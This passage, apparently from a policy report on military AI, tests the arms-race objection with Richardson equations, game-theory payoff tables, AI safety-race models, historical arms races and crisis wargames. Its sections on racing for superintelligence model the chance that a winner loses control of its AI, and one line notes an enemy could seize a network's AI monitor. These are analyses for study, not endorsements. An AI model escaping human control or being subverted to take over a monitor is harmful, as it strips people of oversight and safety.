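The left side of the top equation is the speed at which the first state builds up its arms. The term *ay* is its reaction to the rival, which grows with the rival's stock of arms. Richardson called *mx* fatigue, because maintaining existing arms leaves less money for new ones. The constant *g* is grievance, the hostility or ambition that would make the state arm even if its rival had no arms. The bottom equation describes the rival in the same way.

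The build-up settles if the product of the two states' fatigue, *mn*, is greater than the product of their reactions, *ab*. If both states have a fatigue of 0.8, a grievance of 1 and a reaction of 0.5, *mn* is 0.64 and *ab* is 0.25, so the build-up settles. While each state has the same amount of arms, *x*, each builds at a rate of 0.5*x* − 0.8*x* + 1, or 1 − 0.3*x*. That rate is 1 when they start from nothing, 0.4 when each has 2 units, and zero when each has 3.33. If both reactions are 0.9 instead, *ab* rises to 0.81, which is greater than *mn*, and the rate becomes 1 + 0.1*x*. Each state then builds faster the more it has, and the build-up continues without limit.

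Even in the stable case, mutual reaction accounts for only about 2.08 of the 3.33 units each state builds. Each would build the remaining 1.25 because of its grievance, even if neither reacted to its rival. The arms-race objection to military AI concerns only the units added by mutual reaction.

One state can sometimes stop a runaway build-up alone. If the first state's reaction stays at 0.9 but the second lowers its own to 0.5, *ab* falls to 0.45 and the build-up levels off at 8.95 units for the first state and 6.84 for the second. The second state has prevented a race without any agreement, but it has about three-quarters of its rival's arms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the rival could do with its lead.

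Adding a third state can undo the stability. Suppose each of three states reacts at 0.5 to each of the other two and has a fatigue of 0.8. Each state's total reaction is then 1.0, which exceeds its fatigue, so all three race, even though any two of them alone would have settled. This matters to the Pentagon because it plans against both China and Russia.

The outcome can also depend on how many arms each state starts with, as Olinick (2024) shows in teaching material on the model. Suppose both reactions are 0.9 but grievance is −0.1, so neither state has a quarrel with the other. Both disarm if each starts with less than 1 unit of arms, but they still race if each starts with more than 1. Restraint is therefore easier before the build-up has gone far.

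Governments also take time to react. In *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, Faria and Martynyuk (2026) added a delay to account for intelligence work, parliamentary debate and factory construction. By their formula, the stable example above stays stable only if the delay is below about 1.2 years, taking the coefficients as annual rates. With a longer delay, the two states overtake each other in ever larger swings. But this result assumes each state reacts late to its own arms as well as to its rival's. If only its information about the rival were late, arms levels in the same example would settle however long the delay.

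Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, finds limited evidence that military spending follows stable equations of this kind. Richardson pointed to the rapid growth of spending before the First World War, but that growth could also have come from domestic arms industries pushing up budgets, or from both sides responding to a third country. India and Pakistan seemed to fit the model between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern broke down around the time both became nuclear powers.

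One problem is that *x* could be money, warships or the accuracy of missiles. For AI it could be spending, drones or the quality of software, and each would give different coefficients. A researcher can therefore keep searching until an equation fits. Smith also distinguishes a stable build-up from strategic stability, since two states could stop arming at a level that still gives one of them a reason to strike first. The equations are useful for working out what an assumption implies, but rather poor for forecasting Chinese budgets.

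### A choice between fast and cautious fielding

Richardson wrote that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Game theory instead assumes that each side picks its best move given what the other might do.

Suppose two states must each decide whether to field a new AI tool fast, with little testing, or cautiously. With invented payoffs, each state gets 3 if both are cautious. If only one is fast, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0.5. If both are fast, neither gains a lead and each gets 2. Each fast mover also causes accidents, such as a false alarm in a crisis, that reduce both states' payoffs by *d*, so each state loses 2*d* if both are fast.

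The table shows what one state gets from each choice.

| Accident cost *d* | Cautious, rival cautious | Fast, rival cautious | Cautious, rival fast | Fast, rival fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| 1.2 | 3 | 4 − 1.2 = 2.8 | 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7 | 2 − 2.4 = −0.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 | 2 − 4 = −2 |

At an accident cost of 0.5, each state does better by moving fast, whatever its rival does. Both therefore move fast and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both were cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Talks alone achieve little, because a state that believed its rival's promise of caution would do even better by breaking its own.

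An agreement then needs verification and a penalty, but the verification can be imperfect. A state that cheats gains 0.5 in that round. If its rival detects the cheating and both move fast in the next round, the cheater gets 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2. A one-in-four chance of detection is therefore enough to cancel the gain, provided the states expect another round.

At 1.2, each state prefers to be cautious if its rival is cautious and fast if its rival is fast. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts instead of chasing hares. Caution gains a state 0.2 if the rival is cautious and loses it 0.3 if the rival is fast, so caution is the better choice only if the state is at least 60% confident that its rival will be cautious. Talks can provide that confidence, and verification mainly reassures each side that the other is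 doing what it already wants to do. Visits to test sites or an exchange of test plans might be enough.

At a value of 2, caution is always the better choice, so neither state needs an agreement. Talks are still useful if one state underestimates the danger, because the other can show it evidence of accidents.

At 1, a state stops wanting to outrun a cautious rival, and at 1.5 it stops wanting to match a fast one. A planner who uses a one-sided inequality like the one behind Hegseth's memorandum has to fix the rival's choice first, and so compares only two of a row's four payoffs. The harm that a state's accidents do to its rival does not affect the state's choice, which is one reason both can end up worse off.

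Different tools belong in different rows. A faulty forecast of pump failures does almost no harm to China, and two air forces may both be better off if they adopt such forecasts quickly. An accident involving a tool that recommends targets could do much more harm. Negotiators would probably do better to single out the few dangerous tools than to try to slow military AI as a whole.

### Racing to the bottom on safety

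The fielding game offers only two levels of caution, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each competitor choose how much safety to give up. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

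A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead in capability. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the laggard can overtake it by going just below 0.5, and will do so because an almost even chance of success is better than losing. To prevent this, the leader cuts its own safety to 0.3. The laggard could then win only by abandoning every precaution, and would gain nothing by doing so. The leader wins with a 70% chance of disaster, which would be lower if its lead were larger.

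The example also shows how knowledge can be dangerous, since the leader cut its safety because it knew that the laggard was close. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the formulas give these risks:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% |
| Its own capability only | 33% |
| Every team's capability | 42% |

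A team that knows nothing about any team's capability cannot tell whether cutting safety would change who wins, but it can tell that doing so would make its own victory more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut safety, but it wins only if its rival is also weak, which limits the risk. When every team's capability is public, two strong teams will also cut safety if they are close in capability, and close races are more common than races between two weak teams.

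Halving enmity lowers the risk with full knowledge from 42% to 23%. Having five teams instead of two raises it to 67%. Armstrong and his co-authors recommend building trust and merging projects, and they note that a drawback of keeping capabilities secret is that it makes trust harder to build.

In the earlier model, the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) changed that one assumption by adding luck, and reached a different conclusion about secrecy. They use "decisiveness" to mean how much a small lead matters. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1, 73% at 5 and 98% at 20.

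When decisiveness is low, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, and even close rivals gain little by cutting safety. In the paper's main example, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness exceeds about 6. Total ignorance is never worse than private knowledge, but an air force usually knows something about its own capabilities.

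A slightly better planning tool will seldom decide a war, so openness probably does more good than harm for most military software. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect little corner-cutting over a next-generation fighter or tank, even between bitter rivals, because losing such a race leaves a state only slightly worse off than winning it. Without pressure from rivals, schedules and funding deadlines can still lead programmes to cut testing, as happened with the V-22.

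In another respect, ordinary adoption is more dangerous than a race with a single winner, because China and the United States will both field AI tools and both can have accidents. Emery-Xu and colleagues tested a version of the model in which the loser's safety also counts, and found that states then invest less in safety. Each state bears the full loss of speed from its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit.

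Trager also worked on two models of how a gap between rivals affects risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that a state far behind usually waits, while one closer behind may gamble on a risky technology if hostility is high. On the evidence so far, China is slightly behind in AI models and the United States is well behind in making drones, so each might be tempted to gamble in a different field. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager describe a bargain in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. Without outside enforcement, the bargain holds only if both keep gaining from it.

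Stafford and his co-authors also found that safety research can backfire, because a state may start using a technology it had previously thought too risky. The fielding game can reproduce this. When the harm from an accident is 1.2, two states that trust each other are cautious and get 3 each. Suppose engineers reduce the harm to 0.9. A state that moves fast alone now gets 3.1, which is more than 3, so both move fast and each ends up with 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. Further improvements help, and each state gets 1 once the harm falls to 0.5. If states would have fielded the tool quickly anyway, every improvement helps, and Hegseth's orders suggest that the Pentagon is often in that position.

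### Races for superintelligence

Armstrong and his co-authors had in mind an AI so powerful that the first to build it would gain an enormous advantage. Researchers now usually call this a race for superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every economically relevant field. Ordinary military adoption gives no such advantage to whoever is first. An air force that buys a maintenance tool a year late loses a year of savings but still gets the tool.

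Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, much like the stag hunt, rather than the prisoner's dilemma that many advocates of racing describe, in which stopping is always a mistake. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, a race for it could provoke a great-power war or end with nobody in control of the AI. States that put survival first should then prefer a joint halt, if they can trust each other to keep it.

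In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad a loss of control would have to be for a moratorium to serve each state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control. They measure the harm from losing control in multiples of the value of a safe win.

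For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little doubt about the technology, the formulas give two thresholds. If the harm from a loss of control is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. These three ranges correspond to the three rows of the fielding game.

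A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If the winner's advantage falls by 30%, the lower threshold drops to about 0.8. When one state is well ahead, it can also happen that the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. A moratorium would then have to give the laggard some reason to stop.

Human extinction would presumably be far more than nine times as bad as winning would be good, so on these numbers a leader who accepted the 15% figure and thought that losing control meant extinction would pause. In practice, the decision depends on whether leaders believe both claims. Roussel and colleagues cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024 as signs that concern is growing. But the president's June 2026 order put adoption first, so public concern has not yet turned American policy towards a pause. Two of the seven co-authors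 are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence. Their affiliation doesn't affect the algebra, but it is a reason to look for evidence on the other side.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that adding shared risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. The race may also be partly avoidable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it. A planner can agree with both papers and still want better maintenance software quickly, because the case for restraint depends on a catastrophe that such software could not cause.

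### Whether AI favours attack or defence

The security dilemma is milder when defence is easier than attack, because weapons that a state buys for its own safety then threaten its neighbours less. States would then react less strongly to each other's arms in Richardson's equations, and would lose less by being slow in the fielding game.

Suppose a lone fast mover gets 3.2 instead of 4 and its cautious rival gets 1.8 instead of 0.5. With an accident loss of 0.5, caution now yields 3 and moving fast yields 2.7 if the rival is cautious. If the rival is fast, caution yields 1.3 and moving fast yields 1. The prisoner's dilemma therefore disappears without an agreement between the two states, even though the tool and its accidents are unchanged.

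Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues at RAND (2026) studied how AI could affect four military competitions: quantity versus quality, hiding versus finding, centralised versus decentralised command, and cyber attack versus cyber defence. None of these is simply a contest between an invader and a defender, so the findings have to be translated into those terms.

ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* gives an example in which 300 advanced autonomous fighters face 950 cheap drones, and each fighter is nine times as lethal as a drone. It uses Lanchester's square law, a First World War model in which a force's strength is the quality of its units times the square of their number. The fighters score 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones score 950² = 902,500, so the drones win.

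The drones could also be the cheaper force. The study estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would, so 950 drones would cost about two-thirds as much as 300 jets at the J-20's price.

The square law assumes that every aircraft can fire at any of the enemy's. If the aircraft met one at a time, strength would rise only in proportion to numbers, and the fighters would win by 2,700 to 950. Real air battles fall between these two cases. Even if the larger force does win, large numbers can help either side. A defender with thousands of drones is hard to invade, while an attacker could use the same drones to use up the defender's missiles.

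The findings on hiding are slightly more favourable to defence. Sensors and AI can find more targets, but AI can also direct swarms of decoys, generate fake radio traffic and time movements for when no satellite is overhead. According to ScienceBlog, no amount of computing power is guaranteed to combine data from many sensors in time. A state could use these hiding methods to protect its missile launchers, but also to conceal preparations for an attack.

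Attackers currently have the advantage in cyber conflict because they need to find only one flaw, while defenders have to protect everything. AI could reduce that advantage by helping programmers remove flaws before they release software. But the AI tools would also become targets, and an enemy who took over a network's AI monitor could control the network.

Nuclear forces matter most for strategic stability. Rendall and colleagues describe analysts' fears that AI could find submarines and mobile launchers or enable missile defences to stop every incoming missile, leaving a state unable to retaliate. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures to defeat these uses of AI. RAND's work on decoys partly supports his view. But even if the fear is mistaken, it could make a government quick to fire in a crisis.

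Whether AI favours attack or defence seems to depend largely on what planners buy. Decoys, hardened shelters and better-written code protect the buyer and pose little threat to other countries' forces. Software that searches for mobile missile launchers does threaten those forces, whatever the buyer intends. An air force that wants to adopt AI quickly could therefore start with the tools that give its rivals the least reason to respond.

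### Payoffs and perceptions

Planners cannot get the actual payoffs from the models. Nobody has measured the value of a lead in planning software or the accident cost of a targeting tool, and one air force's trials cannot show how a rival values either. Small errors in these estimates matter near the points where the best choice changes. Suppose the true accident cost is 1.2, but one planner believes it is 0.9. He moves fast, expecting 3.1, and gets 2.8. The rival then moves fast too, so one planner's error leaves each side with −0.4.

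The two states would both hurry in a prisoner's dilemma, and also in a stag hunt if neither trusted the other. Their budgets and test schedules could look the same in either case, so watching them would not reveal which game they are in. Talks might be enough to end the race in a stag hunt, but ending it in a prisoner's dilemma would require inspection and penalties. An official who assumes a prisoner's dilemma may dismiss talks as pointless and so never learn that the rival would have held back.

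Planners can also misjudge who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often unreliable. Two governments could each conclude that they had the advantage and enter a war expecting to win.

Beliefs about the pace of progress also matter, because a state that overestimates how decisive a race is will cut safety without good reason. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 against hype about language models, citing experts who thought transformative AI was decades away. Three years later, Rendall and colleagues report that many now expect AI to match people in most cognitive work within a decade. Dismissing fast progress as hype can also do harm, because it leaves less time to prepare for the risks.

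Most of these models also treat a state as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues concede that parties, officials and companies play their own strategic games inside each country, and that four-year election cycles can favour short-term choices. The Pentagon has a similar problem on a smaller scale, because Hegseth asked the CDAO to measure speed but not accidents. An accident may do almost no harm to an official whose career depends on those measurements, however much it harms the country.

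## The historical record: past arms races, war and invention

Political scientists have counted how often states that armed against each other ended up fighting. Their estimates range from about one in four to more than four in five, mostly because the researchers disagreed about what to count.

Michael Wallace started the argument in 1979 with a count of 99 serious disputes between great powers. His test for an arms race multiplied the estimated growth rates of the two sides' military spending before each dispute, so a pair scored highly only if both were increasing their spending quickly at the same time. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race by this measure, 23 became wars.

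Paul Diehl tried to reproduce Wallace's count in 1983 and could not. One problem was that Wallace multiplied the two states' growth rates in military spending. A one-sided build-up, with one state growing at 50% a year and its rival at 2%, therefore scored 100, the same as two states each growing at 10%. Wallace had also split the world wars into separate disputes for each pair of countries, so those two wars supplied most of his evidence. One pair was the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, though both had armed because they had been fighting other enemies for years. Diehl recoded the disputes and counted an arms race only if both sides' military spending had grown by an average of at least 8% a year over the previous three years.

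Susan Sample tried to settle the matter in 1997 by testing the competing measures on the different lists of disputes. She found a positive and statistically significant link whichever measure or list she used, and the link remained when she left out the contested pairs from the world wars. The last row of the table shows one of her tests, which applied Diehl's measure to a larger set of disputes.

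| Study | Wars among disputes after a race | Wars among other disputes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Diehl and Sample disagree less than it seems. Both found that disputes escalated more often after an arms race. But Diehl had only 13 races, so one war more or fewer would have moved his rate by almost eight points, and he could not rule out chance. With Sample's numbers, chance would produce a gap this large only about three times in 10,000. Wallace's 82% was therefore probably a product of his coding, but a tripling of the risk is harder to dismiss.

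In later work, Sample found the link among major powers only before 1945, according to Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou, who reviewed this research for a study of Greece and Turkey. Nuclear weapons are the obvious explanation, but major powers have fought each other so rarely since then that statistics can't show much either way. The period after 1945 is the closer match for a planner thinking about China.

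### Does the race cause the war?

All three counts cover only disputes, so they can hide any deterrent effect of arms races. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals race and 100 do not. Racing deters 80 pairs in the first group from any confrontation, and of the 20 that still have a dispute, five go to war. In the second group, every pair has a dispute and ten go to war. A researcher who looks only at disputes will find that 25% escalate after a race and 10% without one, and may conclude that racing is dangerous, even though it halved the number of wars.

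Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, dealt with this by first identifying arms races, whether or not a dispute followed. Among pairs of strategic rivals (states whose leaders regard each other as enemies) between 1816 and 1993, they looked for periods in which both states were arming in response to each other. The pairs that raced had more disputes and more wars than the others, whereas they should have had fewer disputes if arms races deterred.

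That still does not show that arms races cause wars, because states also arm when they expect a war. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, asked researchers to separate three possibilities. A race might lead to war directly, it might do so indirectly, perhaps by strengthening hawks at home, or the link might be spurious because hostility between the states caused both. Gibler and colleagues tried to allow for the spurious case by modelling disputes and wars as separate processes, and races remained associated with both. But their model could correct only for hostility they could measure, and no dataset records what cabinets privately feared.

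Individual cases show causation running both ways between arms races and war. *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?*, from History News Network, recounts that in 1939 Hitler accepted that the arms race had turned against Germany, whose rivals had greater resources, and decided to risk a general war. He wanted conquest anyway, so the race probably affected when the war began more than whether it happened.

The Greek case is better evidence for the arms-race objection. After the Greek navy defeated the Ottoman navy in the First Balkan War, the Ottomans ordered two dreadnoughts, the most powerful battleships of the time. Greece ordered its own, but they were due later. Nioutsikos and colleagues describe how the Greek prime minister and a leading staff officer began to consider attacking before the balance shifted. The First World War then broke out, and Britain seized the Ottoman ships for its own fleet.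 Spending figures alone would not show how close the build-up came to causing a war.

Newer evidence on military spending is more reassuring. In *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) followed 161 countries over 75 years and found no effect of higher spending on the chance of conflict in the next two or three years. A 12% rise in spending went with a 2% fall in the chance of conflict ten years later. Countries were in conflict in 26% of the years studied, so this is a drop to about 25.5%. The true drop may be slightly larger, because countries also arm when they expect conflict, which makes spending look more dangerous than it is.

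Civil wars account for most of this result, however, and a government that deters rebels by buying weapons can still alarm its neighbour. Benmelech and Monteiro found no significant effect in either direction on direct conflict between two states. They also measured spending by any country for any reason, while Gibler and colleagues looked for two rivals arming together.

### When racing is the best choice

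A planner cannot judge from an average over two centuries whether a particular build-up is wise. Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, asked whether arming was the state's best option. If it was, the danger comes from the state's situation, and holding back would have been worse even if arming provoked a war. If it was not, the build-up is "suboptimal", and the state has made itself less safe by choosing it. Elsewhere he lists conditions that can justify racing, such as attack being easier than defence or a new technology making a leading power's existing weapons obsolete.

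Glaser applied this test to build-ups that included the German navy before 1914, the Japanese and American navies between the wars, and the American nuclear arsenal. He judged that nearly all the states had armed suboptimally, according to a review of his article from the Austrian Ministry of Defence. Germany, for example, already had a formidable army, and by building a fleet that Britain saw as a threat to its survival, it helped push Britain towards France and Russia. The reviewer doubted that examples from an age of evenly matched powers could guide a United States with no equal, an objection that was stronger in 2004 than it is now.

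Planners have to apply Glaser's test using estimates of the rival, without the archives that historians can consult later. American estimates were badly wrong in at least three important cases.

### The bomber gap

Between 1954 and 1957, American intelligence believed the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range bombers or soon would. Much of the alarm was about one jet, the M-4. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken races, reports that the Soviets had only 30 M-4s in 1956 and built only 93 in total, and that design flaws kept the jet from reaching the continental United States.

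Over the same years the American fleet grew to more than 2,500 bombers. The false estimate cannot explain all of this growth, because the Air Force had ordered many of its medium bombers during the Korean War. The Soviets also had a slower bomber with a longer range, the Tu-95. Still, the United States spent some money on matching a fleet that did not exist. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains that when better information removed the fear of bombers, a fear of missiles replaced it.

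### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit that October. By the summer of 1958, the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961 and thousands later in the decade. With that many, Moscow might have destroyed most American bombers on the ground. A later forecast in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* was for 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961, and the Air Force's intelligence chief favoured the high end.

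In 1961 a new estimate counted four, all at one site. The United States had about 40.

American analysts had little evidence. Howard Stoertz, who worked on the estimates, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1986) that Soviet missiles could be anywhere along a huge rail network and that U-2 spy planes could not photograph enough of it. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made things worse by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". But the thin evidence did not make the error inevitable, since British analysts estimated ICBMs more accurately from much the same raw intelligence. They did poorly on shorter-range missiles, so they were not better at missile estimates in general.

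The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) adds that officials sidelined lower estimates from the Army and Navy. Each service had money at stake, and the Air Force, which had the highest estimates, stood to gain most from a missile programme. The CIA later defended its forecasters in a draft talking paper, *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968). The agency conceded that the estimates had contributed to the crisis but blamed it on the shock of Soviet successes and on public comparisons of what the Soviet Union might build with what the United States planned to build.

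*Are you really in a race?* suggests that the American sprint brought large ICBM forces forward by about five years. That is a guess about what would have happened without the sprint, but the direction seems right. The earlier arrival of ICBMs also meant that presidents sooner had only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

### The German atomic bomb

The physicists who urged Britain and the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany would get one first. Many were Jewish émigrés from Europe, and Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, notes that this background played a significant part in their fears. The fear was reasonable, because chemists in Germany had discovered fission. But in June 1942 the German leadership decided against a full programme. Its advisers thought a bomb would take three or four years, too late to affect the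 war, and the factories needed the materials and workers for other weapons.

The Allies did not know this, so they sent an intelligence team, the Alsos Mission, into Europe behind the advancing armies to find out. Two Italian physicists told the team that a German bomb would have taken at least a decade, according to the Nuclear Museum. The museum's *The Race for the Bomb* reports that by November 1944 the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, had concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon.

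The Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, continued after the German danger faded. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but very few of his colleagues did. By then the project had a new purpose in the war with Japan, employed a large workforce and had already spent a great deal of money. It tested a bomb in July 1945, after Germany had surrendered, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

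At its peak, the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American national output. Soviet spies stole secrets from it that helped the Soviet Union test its own bomb in 1949. *Are you really in a race?* estimates that the project brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, assuming no country would have paid for such a rapid programme in peacetime.

Yet starting the project was probably right by Glaser's test. If there was even a 10% chance that Hitler would have the only atomic bomb, it was worth spending 0.4% of output to guard against it. Continuing after November 1944 needed a separate justification, because that danger had passed. There may have been one, but few of the people who had joined to beat Germany seem to have asked whether there was.

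Writers chose these three cases because the fears proved false, so they don't show how often intelligence estimates are exaggerated. American officials also made the opposite mistake. They expected the Soviets to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets had one by 1949, four years after the war. A planner who discounts every alarming estimate of China risks repeating that mistake.

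### Does rivalry speed up invention?

The missile gap also produced one of the better arguments for racing. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird, 2013) describes how the CIA turned to new reconnaissance technology because American agencies had few human sources inside the Soviet Union. President Eisenhower approved Corona, a photographic satellite, early in 1958. After repeated failures, a capsule returned in August 1960 with film showing more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined had covered.

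Without the rivalry, somebody would eventually have photographed the Earth from orbit, but probably much later. NASA launched its first civilian satellite for surveying land in 1972, and its pictures were far coarser. Rivalry therefore seems to have produced the technology at least a decade earlier, and the technology made both sides' forces easier to count. The atomic project is an even clearer example of rivalry speeding up invention. Neither case shows that the first country to invent something will make the best use of it.

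Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later ran the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it. Poor states can't afford expensive innovations, and even rich states can fail to adopt those that require reorganisation, because established branches resist changes to their jobs. Britain had the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck, in 1918, but its air force controlled naval aircraft for most of the next two decades. By the Second World War, the American and Japanese navies had overtaken Britain in carrier aviation.

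Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding argues that a country gains more by spreading a general-purpose technology through every industry than by dominating the newest industry, which is commonly seen as the way countries rise. Spreading a technology this widely takes decades and needs large numbers of ordinary engineers. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in synthetic dyes, but the United States did more to spread machine-made, interchangeable parts and became the leading economy. Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s, but the United States put computers to wider use.

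Both theories have limits. The gains Ding describes take decades, but an air force might have to fight in three years. The atomic bomb mattered as soon as one country had it, without needing to spread more widely. Horowitz also accepts that early adopters can gain a great deal when others find an innovation hard to copy.

Both authors want armed forces or economies to absorb technology sooner, so planners could read either as supporting speed, but Hegseth's 30-day rule concerns how soon new models arrive. In Horowitz's terms, a model that arrives within 30 days adds little if no squadron has changed its work to use it. The Air Force's long wait for a data catalogue was also an organisational failure, which getting models sooner would not have fixed.

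### What carries over to software

The statistical findings transfer poorly to military AI. Every count of arms races used growth in military spending or something close to it, and a state can improve its software a great deal without a visible rise in its budget. China's announced defence budget has grown by about 7% a year recently, so Diehl's 8% rule would not class today's rivalry as an arms race, however fast its AI programmes grew. Commercial progress also causes the opposite error, which is to count a race where none exists. Nioutsikos and colleagues warn that two states can build up their arms at the same time by coincidence, particularly when technology is changing everywhere, and companies are now changing it for civilian customers.

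The lesson about mistaken estimates is more useful. Satellite photographs could end the missile gap because launch sites are large and fixed, but they can't show how good a targeting model is. The engineer Missy Cummings, cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that a state can fake advances in AI fairly easily and so lure rivals into chasing something that may be unachievable. Khrushchev's boast worked for about four years, and a similar boast about software might work for longer. That uncertainty could matter in the dispute over Taiwan, because *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* (2013) found that races are most likely when uncertainty is high and the stakes are plain, as in territorial disputes.

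Commercial AI is easier to assess than ICBMs were in one respect, because American engineers can test a public Chinese model on the day it appears. Such tests can also show that a country has underestimated its rival. In 2022 the Bulletin played down talk of an "AI gap", pointing to American dominance in chips, research and talent, but the best Chinese models have since come close to the American ones. Outsiders cannot test the version an army has trained on its own data, or whether its officers use it well.

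Even with the American bomb's secrets, the Soviets needed reactors, uranium and several years to build their own. A copied AI model can run the same day on suitable computers, so if a country rushes to build one because of a false alarm, its rival may have it almost at once. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, expect smaller wars to add to this problem by showing which AI tools work in battle and spreading them.

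Their evidence so far fits Horowitz's argument, though. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and investigators have since looked into reports that cartel members joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly attack drones. The attacks had grown before those reports, so training in Ukraine cannot explain the rise. But if the reports are true, cartels that could already buy drones still thought it worth sending people to a war to learn to use them.

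## Wargames and survey experiments: how people and AI models behave in crises

There have been few crises in which both sides relied on AI, so researchers simulate them. In a wargame, players act as governments or commanders and respond to an invented crisis over several moves. In a survey experiment, respondents read nearly identical texts in which one or two details vary at random, and the researcher checks whether their answers change. Some researchers now replace the human players in wargames with language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which can play many games at little cost.

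These experiments are relevant to two steps of the arms-race objection. The first is that rivals see a build-up as a threat and respond to it. The second is that faster, less-tested systems make escalation more likely.

### Games with human players

In an exploratory game that RAND ran for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), players could choose how much freedom to give their autonomous systems, and they changed the settings to signal resolve. The speed of the systems then led to unintended escalation. A player who shows resolve by taking people out of a decision also leaves less time to notice a mistake.

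The RAND researchers also thought that crewed forces might deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines would probably be worse than people at reading signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. One game can show that unintended escalation is possible, but not how often it would happen or whether slower systems would have prevented it.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes an experiment run in two exercises in early 2023. The 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, made decisions for a fictional Green State. Its nuclear-armed rival, Purple State, was in a dispute with Green's small ally. CSIS randomly split the players into two groups and gave both the same account of the crisis and the military balance. One group also learned how far Purple had built AI into its forces and government, while the comparison group knew only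 that Purple had some AI.

In the first round, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24, which CSIS had graded from 1 (gentle) to 6 (forceful). On average, the two groups were about equally forceful, but the uninformed players probed more, with 60% of their choices at level 3, compared with 36% in the informed group. By the third round, Purple had struck Green's airfields, ports and early-warning radars. The uninformed players now chose a significantly more aggressive conventional response, which they defended as "escalating to de-escalate", but they stayed below the nuclear threshold.

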